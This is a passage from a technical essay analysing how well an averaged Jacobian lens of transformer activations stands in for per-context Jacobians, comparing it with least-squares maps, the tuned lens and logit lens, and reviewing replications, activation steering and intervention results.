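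*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tests gating more directly by replacing MLPs with linear functions, whose slopes are the same in every context. In layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, this raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.6–2.5%. So most of the slope changes in these layers seem to matter little for predicting the next token.

They could still matter for the Jacobian. The function h + 0.01 sin(100h) never differs from the straight line h by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from 0 to 2. Over a wide range of inputs, the relative variance of that slope is about one third. Replacing the function with h would barely change its output but would remove all the variation in its slope.

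Most MLP computations were nearly linear, so the linear replacement failed mainly on the small minority that needed the nonlinearity. Context predicted which computations these were much better than token identity did. If slopes vary in a similar way, a few contexts could account for much of the gating effect, and an experiment with a few dozen prompts could easily miss them.

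## What one averaged Jacobian can and cannot stand in for

Variation in the Jacobians matters more for some uses of the mean Jacobian J̄ than for others. J̄ can be used to predict the effect of a small change in one prompt, to predict the final activation, or to find directions that matter across many prompts. The relative variance V measures the average error only for the first use.

| Use of J̄ | What it has to match | Suitable test |
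|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of a small change δ | J_c δ | V, or its counterpart for one direction |
| Predict the final activation | The activation the model computes | Share of variance explained on new text |
| Find directions that matter across prompts | Concepts the model works with | Recovery of known concepts, and interventions |

A low V doesn't guarantee a good prediction of the final activation. Suppose that activation is h + b_c, where b_c is what attention brings in from other tokens. The derivative with respect to h is 1 in every context, so V is 0, but J̄h omits b_c, however large it is. The prediction can also be accurate when V is well above 0. For the function h + 0.01 sin(100h) from the previous section, the V of the slope is about one third, yet J̄h, which equals h, is never off by more than 0.01.

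V is no better as a guide to which directions the mean keeps. If half the contexts have the Jacobian diag(10, 1) and half have diag(10, −1), V is only about 0.01. But the mean is diag(10, 0), so a lens built from it omits the second coordinate, which affects the output in every context. In the earlier example of diag(1, 3) and diag(1, −3), V is 0.9, but the mean still keeps the first coordinate.

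### Steering with one fixed set of Jacobians

Skifstad and colleagues need predictions of how a change spreads through the network, because they steer activations at every layer. Their controller is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineering method that weighs the remaining error against the size of the correction. At layer k it adds this push to the last token's activation z_k:

u_k = (β_k* − v_kᵀz_k) K_k v_k

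Here v_k is the direction of a feature, such as non-toxic language, and β_k* is the target for the activation's component along it. The method recomputes the gap in brackets for every token. The matrix K_k comes from one-block Jacobians that Skifstad and colleagues compute once and reuse for every prompt. They justify this reuse by the subspace alignment between Jacobians.

Each of these fixed matrices is the Jacobian at the mean activation of a set of example prompts, which can differ from the mean Jacobian even in the ReLU layer F(h) = h + 2 · max(0, h − 1). If half the contexts have h = 0.5 and half have h = 3, the mean derivative is 2, but the derivative at the mean activation of 1.75 is 3. J̄ has the smallest average squared error of any fixed matrix, so V is only a lower limit on the relative error of a Jacobian taken at the mean activation.

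The linearisation error of a block φ around a reference activation z̄ is

r(δ) = φ(z̄ + δ) − φ(z̄) − Aδ,

where A is the Jacobian at z̄. If the Jacobian changes smoothly, ‖r(δ)‖ is at most ½L‖δ‖² for some constant L, so doubling the deviation can quadruple the error. Skifstad and colleagues derive from this a bound on how far a steered run can stray from its reference. To test it, they took the reference and its Jacobians from one run and steered a different prompt towards it. In ten such runs on Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. When they steered a Japanese prompt towards activations from computer code, the linearisation error grew and the bound became looser, but the actual tracking remained stable.

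L was estimated from the largest error in sampled runs, so similar runs should stay within the bound. Feedback can also compensate for a wrong Jacobian. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, but the controller is designed for a factor of 1 and subtracts 0.9 times the measured deviation. If the factor were 1, 10% of the deviation would remain after each layer. Instead 60% remains, which still leaves only 8% of the original after five layers. Stable tracking is therefore weaker evidence of similar Jacobians than an accurate prediction without feedback would be.

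Comparison with a simpler controller, which has the same targets but reacts only to the measured error, gives some idea of what the Jacobians contribute. On Gemma-2-2B, the simpler controller reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.80%, while the controller with fixed Jacobians reduced it to 0.18%, with slightly higher perplexity. On Qwen-2.5-32B the two were close, at 0.28% and 0.22%. The simpler controller did better with weaker targets, so the Jacobians seem to help mainly when the targets are strong. These results are for matrices that span one block, with a correction after each, whereas a lens matrix has to cover dozens of blocks without any correction.

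### The least-squares argument

To predict the final activation y from h, the natural standard is the matrix W* that, together with a constant offset, gives the smallest average squared error:

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Yan and colleagues argue that J̄ approximates this matrix. The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let y = f(h), and let p be the probability density of h. Integration by parts gives

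E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh,

provided that f(h)p(h) vanishes far from the centre. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then p′(h) = −p(h)(h − μ)/σ², and so

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h).

The right-hand side is the least-squares slope. For example, if f(h) = h³ and h is a standard Gaussian, the average slope is 3E[h²] = 3 and the least-squares slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²] = 3. The same steps work for vectors, with J̄ in place of the average slope.

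Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are "notoriously non-Gaussian", with heavy-tailed outlier features and a few values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this with an exact formula for the gap:

W* − J̄ = E[(y − E y) r(h)ᵀ], with r(h) = ∇log p(h) + Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ)

The vector r(h) is zero everywhere only if the activations are Gaussian. The dispute is therefore about the size of the gap.

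If the ReLU layer's activations form two narrow clusters, around 0.5 and 3, the outputs are about 0.5 and 7. A line with slope 2.6 passes through both points, so least squares predicts the output almost perfectly. The mean slope is 2, and a line with that slope is off by 0.75 at each cluster even with the best offset. However, the mean slope is better for predicting the effect of small changes in the activations. The true slopes are 1 and 3, so a slope of 2 has an average squared error of 1, compared with 1.36 for a slope of 2.6.

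On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both the gap between J̄ and the best linear map W*, and the error that W* itself leaves, shrink as the source layer approaches the output. They think this explains the poor readouts in early layers. Their total error adds the squared norm of W* − J̄ to the squared error of W*. The exact extra error from using J̄ instead of W* is E‖(W* − J̄)(h − μ)‖², which gives more weight to directions in which activations vary more. The unweighted norm could therefore understate the error caused by a gap along an outlier coordinate.

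Another difficulty would remain even if activations were Gaussian. The derivation treats y as a function of h alone, but in a transformer y also depends on other tokens, whose contributions are correlated with h. Suppose y = h + z, where z comes from earlier tokens and equals 2h plus independent Gaussian noise. The derivative with respect to h is 1 in every context, but the least-squares slope is 3, because h also predicts z.

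*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, cites this kind of difference as a reason to prefer Jacobians for reading activations. If a model is processing something about basketball, regression also picks up the associations that later layers usually add. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny nudge, which triggers few of those additions and so reflects more of what the activation already contains.

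### How well linear maps predict later activations

The tuned lens is closer to a regression. It applies a matrix and an offset to each layer's activation, both trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with the J-lens and the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tuned lens matched the model's next-token probabilities best at every depth. The J-lens did worst, trailing the logit lens through most of the network.

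The J-lens did best at recovering intermediate concepts. On one prompt where Mars is an intermediate step to the answer "red", the J-lens readouts go from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. So a lens that predicts the output well can miss the steps that lead to it.

This comparison does not settle how close J̄ is to W*, because the tuned lens fits probabilities instead of activations and has an offset that the J-lens lacks. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix is almost the identity, and its offset accounts for nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens. The J-lens directions in these layers are nearly perpendicular to those of the tuned lens, so the mean Jacobian is very different from the tuned lens's fitted map.

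Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted linear maps directly to activations, using regularised regression on Gemma 2 2B to predict the residual stream k layers later at the same token. They checked the predictions along feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of more interpretable parts. For predictions of layer 10 from one or four layers earlier, the maps explained more than 95% of the variance (R² > 0.95) in a substantial number of features. Accuracy fell over longer spans and was generally lower for layer 20.

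They also replaced real activations with predicted ones at five of 256 positions and compared the effect on perplexity with that of setting the same activations to zero. The predicted activations raised perplexity less than 1.2% as much as zeroing did for spans under five layers, and 7.1% as much for ten layers. Feeding the map a zero vector instead of the real earlier activation raised perplexity about as much as zeroing, so the map's offset alone cannot explain the result.

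Szablewski and Masiak estimate that linear transport involves 2,198 of the model's 2,304 dimensions over one layer and 1,291 over ten. These figures come from the canonical correlations ρ_i, which measure how well the best-matched directions in the two layers predict each other:

d_eff = (Σρ_i²)² / Σρ_i⁴

The formula for d_eff measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If every ρ_i were 0.1, d_eff would be 2,304, even though a linear map would explain only 1% of the variance in each direction. The R² values and the perplexity test are better evidence that the maps work.

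A map that predicts activations this well could still be far from J̄, as the example with z shows. To test the least-squares argument directly, one could compute J̄ for the same spans of Gemma 2 2B and compare it with the fitted maps.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

A replication published on the forum LessWrong found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The code's derivatives matched finite differences, the measured effects of small changes, so a simple programming error is unlikely. But the test differed from the original in several ways.

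| | Original test | GPT-2 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters |
| Prompts for fitting | 1,000 | 30, then 150 |
| What the lens had to recover | Intermediate concepts | The model's next token, and the five tokens that follow |

The small number of prompts probably matters least, since increasing it from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result on GPT-2 small. The change of task matters more, because the J-lens also predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens in the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, so the replication agrees with the original on that measure.

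The results for later tokens are harder to explain away, since the J-lens averages over later positions. In GPT-2 small, its log-probability for the correct token was 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's at each of the five positions. A gap of 8 nats means it gave the correct token about 3,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to 7.3 for the furthest. However, log-probability heavily penalises confident wrong answers, and fitting a J-lens does not adjust its confidence. Comparing ranks for later tokens would be fairer.

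A lens can also score well on ranks just by favoring common tokens, which are often a good guess. This happened when the replication kept only the largest 1% of the lens matrix's entries. The J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top readouts were only filler such as commas and spaces. The nine different top tokens mentioned earlier come from this reduced lens.

The replication therefore shows that the mean Jacobian predicts GPT-2's output poorly. It did not test intermediate concepts, so it does not show whether the lens can find useful directions in a model this small.

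### Why a lens can settle when the Jacobians disagree

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known concept that the model should use to reach its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the recovery rates for different k into one score.

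They then refitted the lens on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. With about 10 sequences it scored higher than the logit and tuned lenses, and more data improved it only modestly. The review calls the result from a single prompt "pretty respectable" and says 10 prompts are almost as good as 1,000.

The mean Jacobian would converge as prompts are added even if different prompts had dissimilar Jacobians, so its convergence does not show that they are similar. Let J_p be the average Jacobian within prompt p, V_p the relative variance of these averages between prompts, and M_n the mean of J_p over n independent prompts. As with single contexts, the expected squared error of M_n relative to ‖J̄‖² is V_p/((1 − V_p)n), which goes to zero as n grows for any V_p below 1. The table gives the approximate cosine between M_n and J̄ for two values of V_p.

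| Prompts | V_p = 0.5 | V_p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

In both cases, 1,000 prompts are enough to estimate the lens almost perfectly, even though in one case the squared norm of the mean Jacobian is only a tenth of the average squared norm of the individual Jacobians.

The readout can also stabilize before the matrix estimate does. Suppose J̄h has a cosine of 0.3 with the unembedding vector of the right concept, and the estimation error adds a noise vector of the same length as J̄h, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Among 100,000 tokens, the best match to the noise would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it, so the noise would rarely displace the right concept from the top rank. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, because Jacobians from different contexts can share strong output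 directions.

Even the result for one prompt provides little information about individual Jacobians. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so a lens fitted to one prompt is already an average over thousands of matrices.

A small change to the experiment would reveal V_p. Two lenses fitted to separate sets of n prompts have an expected cosine of about

1 / (1 + V_p / ((1 − V_p) n)).

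For example, if two lenses, each averaged over 10 prompts, had a cosine of 0.9, V_p would be about 0.53. If each lens used only one prompt, the cosine would estimate 1 − V_p directly.

### Mean, median and outliers

Heavy-tailed norms can slow this convergence because a few prompts dominate the mean. Besides the medians and the filter for outlying prompts mentioned earlier, Gurnee and colleagues tried leaving out positions with unusually large activations. The entrywise mean and median gave similar lenses, though the mean recovered concepts slightly better for the default target.

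The median can differ greatly from the mean when an entry takes only a few distinct values across prompts. If an entry is 1 in 40% of prompts and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.4 and its median is 0. If it is +1 in 60% and −1 in 40%, its mean is 0.2 and its median is 1. The similar results from the mean and the median suggest that the lens does not depend on a few extreme prompts or on entries that switch between values like these.

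They do not show that V_p is low. Averaging over thousands of position pairs tends to make each entry's distribution across prompts more symmetric, and a symmetric distribution has the same mean and median however large its variance. For example, an entry that follows a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 also has a median of 0.1, but its relative variance is 0.99.

### Keeping only the strongest position pairs

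Yan and colleagues did the opposite and averaged only the largest Jacobians. They fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B to 200 WikiText examples and ranked the source-target pairs by the squared norm of their Jacobians, which they call Jacobian energy. Their score counts the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept is among the top ten tokens.

| Pairs kept | Average over six tasks | Multilingual | Multi-step questions |
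|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 40.07 | 16.58 |
| Top 50% | 18.60 | 38.53 | 15.58 |
| Top 20% | 22.14 | 48.40 | 16.35 |
| Top 10% | 22.00 | 47.38 | 15.78 |
| Top 1% | 16.45 | 31.56 | 13.26 |

Keeping the top 10–20% raised the average by 18%. Multilingual prompts account for about 40% of the gain from the top 20%, and multi-step questions did not improve. A higher score may not mean the lens recovers more concepts, since it could find the same concepts in more places.

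Yan and colleagues regard the pairs with less energy as noise, but random noise is an unlikely explanation because averaging should already remove most of it. The prompt they plot has roughly 3,000 pairs, since 400 are about 13% of the total. Across 200 prompts of that length, the weaker 80% would number about 480,000, and averaging that many matrices would shrink independent errors almost 700-fold. Errors within a prompt are not independent, but the weak pairs may well share a consistent component that makes readouts worse. Comparing the means of the weak and strong pairs would show whether they do.

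Filtering J̄ improves the lens's readout but does not make J̄ a better approximation to the Jacobians. The plain mean already has the lowest average squared error for small changes, so filtering can only increase that error or leave it unchanged.

### Reading and intervening

Interventions test whether the model uses the directions a lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer to match the new concept more often than swapping along the other two lenses' directions.

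The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted to 25 prompts of 128 tokens. The multilingual and typo results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, possibly because of experimental errors or the model's weaker abilities. On multi-step questions, swapping the direction for the final answer worked better than swapping the one for the intermediate concept, so the intervention may have changed the answer directly rather than a step in the reasoning. The review suggests the questions were too easy, with closely related directions for pairs such as France and Paris.

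It also predicts that errors in the lens will matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose a lens direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses for a concept. That may be more than enough to rank the right word first in a readout. But removing the lens direction removes only 25% of the concept's component along its true direction, and adding a push of length 1 along the lens direction moves the activation by 0.5 in the intended direction and by 0.87 in directions unrelated to the concept.
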